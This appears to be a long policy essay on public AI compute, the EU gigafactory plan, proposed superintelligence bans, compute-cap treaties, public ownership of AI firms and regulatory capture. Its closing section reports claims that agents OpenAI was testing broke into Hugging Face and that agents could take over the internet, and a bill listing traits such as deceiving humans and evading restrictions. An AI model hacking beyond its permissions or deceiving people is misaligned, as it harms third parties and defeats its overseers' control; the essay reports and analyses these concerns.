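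EuroHPC defines the minimum size of an AI gigafactory relative to Europe's most powerful AI Factory. In late 2025 the Council of the European Union (2025) put the largest AI Factory at 25,000 advanced chips. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* set out the terms for the two groups of projects.

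| | Smaller gigafactories | Larger gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money for each | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Minimum size when complete | 3 times the largest AI Factory | 4 times the largest AI Factory |
| Chips, starting from 25,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |

The EU could therefore contribute up to €5 billion (4 × €0.5 billion + 3 × €1 billion). National governments must match this, bringing the public total to as much as €10 billion. ERA Portal Austria (2026) reports the same €10 billion, along with at least €20 billion expected from private investors.

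If all seven gigafactories were built to the minimum size, they would have 600,000 chips in total, compared with 400,000 in the 200,000 superchips the think tank proposed. The expected budget of €30 billion is also close to what the think tank asked for. These plans would provide enough money and hardware for a frontier laboratory, but nobody has the job of using all those chips to train one very good model. Companies will lead the gigafactories, and public bodies will buy time on them.

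Even the hardware is uncertain. At the think tank's prices, 600,000 chips with buildings and connections would cost about €37 billion, so investors would have to put in well over the €20 billion minimum. Governments are also behind schedule. Bids were due on 12 November, but EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline to 3 December for one group and 4 February 2027 for the other. The later date gives countries time to approve their share of the money.

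Hoos and Irgens, who lead a European confederation of AI laboratories, accused the Commission in early 2026 of "playing with words". They credit CERN's success to its treaty, its stable public funding and its independence from companies, individual countries and the Commission. CERN also concentrates people and equipment in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn home. Each member country appoints a scientist and a political delegate to CERN's council. The gigafactories have few of these features.

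Hoos and Irgens represent laboratories that could benefit from a real CERN for AI, but they are right about the difference. They would probably also object to the company funding and all-politician board in the think tank's blueprint. Industry money would make the laboratory easier to start but less independent. Two of the think tank's researchers, Reddel and Pataki, even suggest in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that participants receive dividends from commercial models, which would give the laboratory a reason to keep its best models closed.

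### A public model that already exists

Switzerland has built a public model on a much smaller budget. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team published the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for others to reconstruct it.

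In the team's own tests, the larger Apertus averaged 67.5% on six measures of general language understanding. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model of the same size released 14 months earlier, scored 67.3%, and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5 scored 69.8%. The small version of Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.8%. Since a model almost nine times smaller did nearly as well, the close scores are weak evidence of how the larger models compare on hard tasks. The first release of Apertus also lacked the extra training in reasoning that had made the leading models much better at mathematics and programming.

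A rough rule for the number of calculations in a training run is six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

The Swiss team trained Apertus on up to 4,096 chips. One campus in the European plan, with 40,000 superchips each doing about 2 × 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, could do the same training in about 22 hours. Apertus shows that public institutions can train a large, well-documented model, and it is useful for research and for languages that companies neglect. It doesn't show that public institutions can keep up with the frontier, because the Swiss team didn't have the resources to try.

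### A commons or an Airbus

Konwinski wants a research commons that draws on universities, companies, philanthropists and governments. Scientists would get frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art models without joining a private laboratory. He accepts that the commons won't match the largest companies' budgets, but argues that having fewer resources can push researchers towards new designs and safety methods that those companies overlook.

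A shortage of chips sometimes leads to more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for instance, had fewer chips than its American rivals and worked hard on efficiency. But once an efficient method is published, companies with far more chips can use it too. A shared public facility could do valuable science and train many of the people who work at the frontier while staying some distance behind it. That would be a reasonable use of public money as long as its sponsors didn't promise that it would compete at the frontier.

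Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarises a more ambitious plan by Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle. Europe, Canada, Japan and other countries outside the two AI superpowers would jointly create a public-private frontier laboratory. The plan is modelled on Airbus, which European governments set up because no European company could compete with Boeing on its own, and which is now the larger manufacturer.

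Airbus is good evidence that patient governments can break into a concentrated market. But Airbus took more than thirty years to deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a single year. An airliner can stay in production for decades, while a frontier model is out of date within months. An AI consortium couldn't wait for its first products to pay for the next ones, so its members would have to keep increasing their contributions from the start.

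### Do open weights and public compute just move the gatekeeper?

Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that neither open weights nor public compute is enough alone. If weights are open but compute is private, people who want to examine a model depend on whoever owns the chips. If a public body grants access to closed models, that body becomes the new gatekeeper. Lovén thinks providing only one can be worse than providing neither, because powerful companies will adapt to whichever one exists.

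| | Private compute | Public compute |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | The developer decides who may use the model | A public body chooses the users, and the developer can still withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who can pay for chips can run and alter the model | A public body decides who gets free or cheap chips, but users can take the model elsewhere |

The argument about open weights is too strong for people who only want to run a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on two servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Renting those 16 chips at, say, $3 an hour each would cost $48 an hour, and many companies would compete for the business. A customer who dislikes one host can move the same model to another, which isn't possible with Claude or GPT.

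Lovén is right about training, because few organisations own enough chips to train a successor to an open-weight model. The public therefore depends on some company choosing to release the next model too. A country that builds its hospitals' software on an open-weight model can keep that model permanently, but may have no newer one to replace it as it ages.

Public compute programmes are most open to criticism when they spend their money on closed models. The American pilot's partners included OpenAI and Anthropic, which offered researchers credits or access to their models. Even after a committee approved a project, the developer could block the researchers' questions or retire the model halfway through. Researchers who use public compute to train their own models don't face these risks.

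Even with both, someone has to divide up the chips, and a university group that is turned down gains little. But a public committee can publish its criteria, hear appeals and answer to a legislature, and several separate facilities would give rejected applicants another chance. Having such a committee control access instead of a company is therefore an improvement, though a smaller one than supporters of public AI sometimes suggest.

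Lovén accepts that some combinations would work, including public computing cooperatives that must provide open weights. A simple version would require anyone who trains a model on public compute to publish the weights, unless independent safety reviewers object. The EU could still write this condition into its contracts for gigafactory time. But none of this would reduce Nvidia's dominance in chips. Under the European plan, €13 billion of the €31.5 billion would go on Nvidia's hardware.

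### Cost, pay and politics

The larger problem is that the cost recurs. The Centre for Future Generations expects AI chips to last four years on average. Replacing €18 billion of chips and connections over that period would cost €4.5 billion a year, and staff, energy and operations would add €2.3 billion. The total, €6.8 billion a year, is roughly five times CERN's annual budget and would only keep the laboratory's capacity constant. Leading developers' spending on training compute is rising about threefold a year. If that continues, a public laboratory that started level with them and kept its budget flat would spend about a third as much as they do after one year and a ninth as much after two.

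Renting out spare chips would recover some of the money. A laboratory could save more by starting from the best open-weight model instead of training its own, which the Centre for Future Generations recommends if open models stay competitive. The best open models trail the frontier by only months, so a public laboratory could get fairly close to it quickly. The laboratory would then depend on other developers, most of them Chinese, to keep publishing their weights.

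Hiring would be difficult too. The European plan assumes an average cost of €500,000 a year for each of 3,000 staff, which is very generous for a public body. Yet in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Some excellent people would accept less for the freedom to publish. Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited well-known researchers by moving quickly and avoiding bureaucracy. EuroHPC, however, reached only 36 staff in 2023 and blamed a shortage of both administrators and specialists.

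Politicians might also spread the money too thinly, since every member country will want a data centre. Sixteen European countries are already sharing a budget of less than €100 million, or about €6 million each, to train models in their own languages. The think tank would limit governments to strategic decisions, but the choice of sites is a strategic decision they would fight over. American projects also risk budget cuts. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half. Congress refused, but a laboratory can't easily hire people for ten-year projects under that sort of threat.

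### Another competitor, and weights nobody can recall

The LessWrong post that reported the Simon Institute's catalogue opposes a CERN for AI on safety grounds. It argues that the politically realistic version is a laboratory two or three generations behind the leaders, which would do little to make their models safer. It also argues that the real bottleneck is enforcement, so governments should first agree on limits that no developer may cross and then create inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

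Others worry that a successful public laboratory would add another competitor to the race and leave every developer less time for safety. This objection and the objection that the laboratory would fall behind can't both fully apply. A laboratory that is years behind puts little pressure on Anthropic or OpenAI, while one that keeps up can test safety methods on models as strong as theirs. The worst case is a laboratory close enough behind its rivals to alarm them and under political orders to overtake them. Governments could reduce that danger by judging the laboratory on its published research and useful tools instead of how its models rank.

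Open weights carry a separate risk because nobody can recall them, and users with modest skills can remove a model's safeguards. The risk is small for a model like Apertus, which is much weaker than what anyone can already download, but it would be much greater for a public model that could find serious software flaws as well as Mythos can. A public frontier laboratory would therefore have to keep its most dangerous models closed, at least until defenders had caught up. It would have to let vetted outsiders study those models on its own computers, so it could promise scientists fair access but not copies.

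## Should private frontier development be restricted or taken into public ownership?

A public laboratory would let private developers continue as before. Some politicians and researchers want to limit what companies may build, bring their work into a joint project with governments, or give the public half of the companies' shares.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems below that level. Sanders argued that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

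The bill defines superintelligence as any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity or strip it of power, according to Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The sponsors' earlier summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that several models already on sale met that test.

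The bill would still affect current models, because it also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and one is enough. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

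- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company. But the sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the leading developers would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes this one of its main objections, and it is a good one. The trait of deceiving humans may cover even more systems, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

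The penalties go up to 20 years in prison, and Reason points out that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Someone who trained a model knowing it might have a banned trait could therefore be at risk of prosecution.

The pause has a clearer trigger, since it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations). It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, and a board of experts would advise the department. The condition for ending the pause is a weak point,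 because a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The operation count wouldn't cover most specialised medical tools, but the list of traits might, because a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a toxin. The ban as Reason quotes it makes no exception for universities and covers possession, so a biologist could break it by keeping a copy of such a model.

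Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Gary Marcus, who first suggested a CERN for AI, does not endorse it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. An expiry date would partly meet this objection, since Congress would have to vote again once it knew more.

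The bill lapses in January 2027 if the present Congress doesn't pass it. Casar now wants to start the next Congress with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. He thinks some Republicans might support it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

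This narrower idea is better aimed at concentration of control. It would restrict the process that could let one developer pull far ahead of the rest, but let biologists and mathematicians keep their tools. It needs a definition, though, and the current bill doesn't supply one. Reason notes that the term appears only once in the bill. AI already writes much of the leading developers' code, so a total ban on AI assistance would stop nearly all their work. A limit on how much AI may speed up research would be more sensible, but inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records to enforce it.

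### Capping computation by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Sanders bill, and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using today's AI applications.

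To enforce this, the coalition would track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need this long to reach the cap:

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

A cheat with 16 hidden chips is therefore not much of a threat. Ten such clusters working together could reach that point in six months, although the slow connections between them would make it take longer.

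The two limits would affect existing models very differently. The figures for AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 are outside estimates.

| Model | Operations in training | Draft treaty (10²⁴) | Sanders pause (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | about 3 × 10²¹ | Allowed | Allowed |
| ESM3, a protein-design model | about 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Just over the cap | Allowed |
| Apertus, the Swiss public model | about 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Over the cap | Allowed |
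| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Over the cap | Covered |

Such a cap comes closer than any other proposal to the slower path Hassabis said he would have preferred. Specialised scientific models usually need far less computation than general-purpose ones, so a limit on size favours tools like AlphaFold without anyone having to judge a developer's motives. However, general-purpose models, which many scientists also rely on, would largely stop improving.

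A cap could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep models that no newcomer could legally match, because matching them would require a training run above the limit. Governments that adopted a cap would have a much stronger reason to impose equal-access duties and control prices, since new competitors could no longer widen access or hold prices down.

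Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, which weakens any fixed cap. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft treaty addresses this by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence, in addition to banning large training runs. The research ban would keep the cap effective for longer, but it would harm science more than anything else in the draft, because it would put part of computer science off limits and require governments to monitor what researchers work on, in universities as well as companies.

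### If other countries carry on

Politicians most often object that American restrictions would hand the lead to a rival. A treaty that includes China would answer that objection, but the Sanders bill does so only in part. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* said the government would have to pursue international agreements, but American developers would have to stop before any were in place. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that lawmakers have also proposed a ban in Britain, which has no frontier developer as strong as the leading three.

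If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would lose the stronger models that some of them copy through distillation, and they would still be short of chips. That might slow them down, but they are only months behind and wouldn't need to progress very fast to overtake companies that had stopped. If the United States alone paused for a year or more, it would probably lose its lead.

The United States and its allies could press other countries to join a treaty because a few companies control chipmaking. A state that refused would struggle to build a large cluster without ASML's machines or TSMC's factories. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Sanders urged him to negotiate limits with President Xi anyway. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a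 more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Inspections would be a useful first step, because neither country can enforce a cap until it can count the other's chips.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal, an insurance publication, reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

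California's unusually broad Unfair Competition Law lets a judge order a company to stop any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and "unfair" can cover conduct that no other law forbids. Public warnings by a company's executives are helpful evidence, because the company can't easily dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described.

The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and most of the harm these plaintiffs fear has not happened yet. Judges have also declined to apply the law when that would require them to act as regulators. An order here would require a judge to decide which models are too advanced and to supervise five very complex companies. It would bind only those five, so other developers could continue. The suit seems more likely to make the companies disclose internal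 documents, which could be valuable to legislators, than to halt development.

### One project instead of four

Governments could also join private development instead of stopping it. A 2025 proposal would combine American developers and allied governments in a public-private partnership led by the United States. Its author admits that this could cut the number of frontier projects from about four to one. If the four had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would rise from 4 × 25² = 2,500 to 100² = 10,000.

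The best argument for a merger is that competitors duplicate one another's work. In the earlier example, staying at the frontier costs each firm $40 billion a year. Four firms spend $160 billion to produce four rather similar models, while a single project could build one and have $120 billion left for safety research, medicine or anything else its members chose. It would also have less reason to rush, because it would have no domestic rival.

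Science would benefit only if the members spent the savings on it. A project that governments set up to stay ahead of China would be under constant pressure to put the money into a larger model. It would also leave scientists with one committee to persuade. Suppose each of four developers has a 30% chance of backing an unusual but good idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one says yes is:

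1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%

With a single project it is 30%. Real research managers share many tastes, so the true gap would be smaller, but it would still favour several laboratories.

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964, shows how such a partnership can develop. Under the interim agreements it began with, an American company, Comsat, ran the system and held about 61% of the shares. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 gave other members more say, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The United States got a working network quickly because it didn't wait to settle every question of control. Its allies accepted a junior role partly because they could expect a better one later.

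An AI partnership could also proceed in steps, starting with joint security and testing, then sharing data centres, and finally combining training runs. Only the final step would merge four projects into one, so governments could stop before it and keep much of the benefit. The final step would also be the hardest to reverse, because the separate research teams would no longer exist.

Governments can direct AI towards science without a merger. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers with companies' AI models for scientific work. The mission leaves the developers competing, but it does little to reduce concentration because the companies keep control of their models.

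An allied project would be in a strong position internationally because its members could include the Netherlands and Taiwan, which make the chipmaking machines and chips that other countries need. The members could also offer other countries access to the finished model in return for accepting safety rules. China would probably respond by combining its own developers, so the world could end up with two large projects, with each side afraid of the other.

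### The Sanders wealth fund

In June 2026 Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the federal government a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. The shares would go into a public fund, which Sanders estimates would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026).

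If the company pays by issuing new shares, it loses no cash, and its existing owners bear the cost. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has 100 shares and issues another 100 to the fund.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 | 200 |
| The fund's holding | none | 100 shares (50%) |
| An investor with 10 shares | 10% | 5% |
| Value of one share | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of that investor's holding | $100 billion | $50 billion |

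A fund worth $7 trillion implies companies worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone couldn't account for that much, so the estimate must include large companies such as Alphabet. Those companies' owners include pension funds and ordinary savers, many of whom would pay for part of their own dividend.

The annual payments would also be harder to fund than the total suggests. Paying 340 million people $1,000 each would cost $340 billion a year, almost 5% of $7 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't pay dividends, and most large technology companies pay small ones, so the fund would have to sell shares every year. It could do that indefinitely only if the remaining shares kept rising by about 5% a year. Alaska's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, avoids depending on one industry by investing around the world.

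#### Profit or control?

The fund's effect on who controls the models depends on its votes. If its shares carry none, the same people keep running the companies, and only the profits are shared more widely. Even with voting shares, the fund could own half of a company and hold less than half the votes. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founder has 10 special shares with ten votes each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%. If the company issues 100 new ordinary shares to the fund, the fund and the founder each have 100 of 290 votes, about 34%, so neither the government nor the founder can decide alone.

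OpenAI's and Anthropic's unusual structures would limit the fund further. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the board of the business, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its directors. Unless the law changed those arrangements, the government could own half of either company without choosing its leaders. Shareholders also have no say in everyday decisions, such as which laboratories get a restricted model, though executives will usually listen to a shareholder that can replace the board.

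Trump has already shown how a government can own shares in a company without taking control of it. In August 2025 his administration acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants the government had already awarded the company. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But Intel needed money and got something in exchange for the shares, which the AI companies would not.

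Sam Altman proposed a more gradual form of public ownership in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for American adults. If the fund kept all those shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years (0.975²⁷ ≈ 0.5), whereas Sanders's levy would transfer half at once. Altman's plan would give investors time to adjust and would apply well beyond AI, but it too would share wealth while leaving managers in charge.

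#### The critics' case

One policy analyst called Sanders's idea "nutty", and others told Beecher Local that it would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage and drive work offshore. In *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*, Whittington compares it to Soviet socialism. That comparison is weak, because the companies would still compete, set their own prices and answer to the private investors who held the other half of their shares.

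The warning about investment is more serious. A one-time levy on existing shares doesn't make the next data centre less profitable, but it could still deter investors who expect another. If they see a 20% chance of a second levy of the same size, each dollar they invest is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.50 = $0.90, so they will want returns about 11% higher. Founders could also incorporate new companies abroad from the start, but data centres are harder to move, and Congress could tax companies on their American business wherever they were based. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that the government was taking their property without paying for it.

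The fund wouldn't direct AI towards science, since its purpose is to send people money. Congress could change that fairly cheaply by spending one percent of the $7 trillion on science each year. That would be $70 billion, nearly eight times the National Science Foundation's budget. But a government that owned half the industry would also gain from high AI prices and weak competition. Officials might hesitate to break up a company or delay a profitable model if doing so would reduce millions of voters' yearly cheques.

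### When one model serves both science and commerce

None of these proposals would reserve the strongest models for science. Doing so would require a rule that separates scientific from commercial use, even though the same model can check proofs and write advertisements.

Sorting requests by content would work badly because science is such a small part of the total. Suppose a service handles 10 billion messages a week, of which 8.4 million concern advanced science (OpenAI's count for ChatGPT), and a filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would let through 8.3 million scientific messages and about 100 million others, so only one in thirteen approved messages would be scientific. It would also refuse 84,000 scientific messages.

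Approving users is easier than approving individual messages, and the companies already do it in their trusted-access programmes. A regulator could check that someone works at a university or a public laboratory. But approved users could still do commercial work, and many have good reasons to. An academic team that designs a promising protein may start a company to turn it into a drug, and patients benefit only if somebody sells it. Ending access at that point would penalise teams whose research succeeded, while letting them keep it would give biotechnology companies a reason to hire academics for their access.

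Controlling things that an inspector can measure, such as chips and dates, is more practical. A law could require each frontier developer to set aside, say, 5% of its computing capacity for approved researchers, and an auditor could check the logs. The law could also give researchers early access to new models. Hassabis has proposed that developers submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, and vetted scientists could begin work in the same period, once the most urgent safety tests were finished. This would not delay the release any further. Some researchers would secretly use the time for commercial projects, but a month of such misuse would do far less damage than a permanent system for judging everyone's motives.

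## Do safety rules protect the largest developers from competition?

A law that makes developers test their models before release may also help the companies that already have the best ones. Opponents of AI regulation often argue along these lines:

1. Safety rules impose fixed costs, such as audits and compliance staff.
2. Large companies can bear those costs more easily than small ones.
3. Large companies help to write the rules.
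4. Regulation therefore makes the market more concentrated.

Compliance costs alone can hurt small companies, even if officials wrote the rules without consulting anyone. Regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage, is a separate problem and needs a different remedy.

### What compliance costs

If audits, reports and staff cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on them. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so it would spend about 0.015%. The smaller company's share would be 136 times as large.

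Large developers do bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, but $10 million is small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. It would add 2% to the estimated $500 million cost of training GPT-4.5. A start-up that can pay for the chips can also pay for an auditor, but a ten-person company that builds apps could not. That is a good reason to exempt companies that are nowhere near the frontier.

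Delay can cost a newcomer more than paperwork does. If a start-up that spends $50 million a month had to wait 30 days for official tests of its first model, it would spend $50 million with nothing to sell. OpenAI would keep selling its previous model during the same wait.

The fear that regulation protects large companies has some basis in the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which covers small companies as well as large ones. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors, and the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated, largely because sites kept Google's and Facebook's services. Even with such a broad law, the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted among advertising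 suppliers.

### Laws that exempt small developers

American states have aimed their AI safety laws mainly at the largest developers.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
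| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

California and New York count a frontier developer as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so compliance costs fall mainly on the largest firms. If Anthropic pays $10 million to comply and a rival with revenue of $400 million pays little or nothing, the law gives the rival a slight advantage. California's SB 53 puts some lighter duties on smaller developers, but only if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which few companies can afford.

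A company that crosses the threshold takes on the full cost of compliance at once. If it makes a 10% profit on revenue of $500 million, a $10 million compliance cost takes a fifth of that profit. This might persuade a slow-growing company to stay below the threshold, but a successful AI developer can pass it within months and hardly notice the cost.

Fixed fines have the opposite flaw. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, so only its smaller competitors would worry about the fine.

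Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a company can build a very powerful model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory run by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was valued at $32 billion when its website was almost empty. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would cover such companies by also counting what they spend on developing AI, however they classify that spending, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

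In a related 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, such as $1 billion a year, instead of models above a set size. More efficient training methods can make a size threshold obsolete, and a company's budget is harder to disguise. Regulators could also look at how the company guards its model weights and how it uses unreleased models.

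A spending test is fairer to newcomers than a flat rule, since any developer it covers can afford to comply. But it can miss dangerous models, because a small company could distil one cheaply, or alter an open-weight model, and stay below the spending threshold. To reduce this risk, legislators could put a few light duties, such as incident reports, on smaller developers of highly capable models.

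### What the companies propose

Large developers have tried to influence the rules. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, followed by Anthropic on 10 June and Hassabis in July.

| | Who would test models | Could a failed test stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office | No, the developer decides |
| Anthropic | An official regime modelled on aviation safety | Yes, and the government could also reverse a release |
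| Hassabis, for Google DeepMind | A standards body like FINRA, with mostly industry funding | Yes, once a voluntary period ends |

Anthropic's and Hassabis's plans amount to licensing for releases, because they let a tester block a model. OpenAI's plan doesn't give testers that power, so it is less likely to shield large developers from rivals, but it also gives less protection against a dangerous model.

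The most careful study of these proposals is Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology. It reviews OpenAI's plan of the same name provision by provision. OpenAI says its rules shouldn't create unnecessary barriers for start-ups, but Khan replies that audits and tests would still work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier tier. The size of this barrier depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and tests, and OpenAI specifies neither.

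Khan's strongest point concerns CAISI's testing methods, which it would develop with the leading developers, relying partly on their measurements. A law can treat all companies alike and still favour some of them if they designed the tests. For example, the leading companies might devise a safety test around the way their models reason. A newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar design could fail it, or spend months proving that the test doesn't apply.

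Some cooperation with the companies is unavoidable because they have much of the expertise. Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have them independently checked and keep the final say. Khan also questions the private auditors in OpenAI's plan, whom the developers would hire and pay. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the testing themselves. That would remove the auditors' conflict of interest, but CAISI would still need to hire people from the companies, and some would expect to go back. OpenAI's plan has no conflict-of-interest rules for these recruits.

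In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed. A company that saw strict rules as protection from rivals would have supported it. Their behaviour fits a milder form of regulatory capture, in which companies accept rules they can easily meet and resist those that would cost them money.

#### Overriding the states

OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then bar states from regulating the same risks. One national law would help smaller developers most, because separate reports for many states would multiply their fixed costs. But Khan warns of a gap if Congress overrides state laws before the federal tests exist. SB 53 is already in force, while there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers that OpenAI wants CAISI to test for.

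The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated for months according to LawAI, is closer to the state laws. It would cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would have to publish safety frameworks, issue a report before each new frontier model and tell CAISI about accidents. Those duties would do little to entrench any developer. The dispute is mostly about whether to override state law, which Trump officials have sought to do but Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called a "non-starter".

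### The call to slow down

Suspicion of the companies grew when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that in July agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

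Amodei proposed three steps, without asking anyone to stop training models. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

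Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the call. In a personal blog post, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) counted Altman, Musk and Hassabis among these leaders and complained that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

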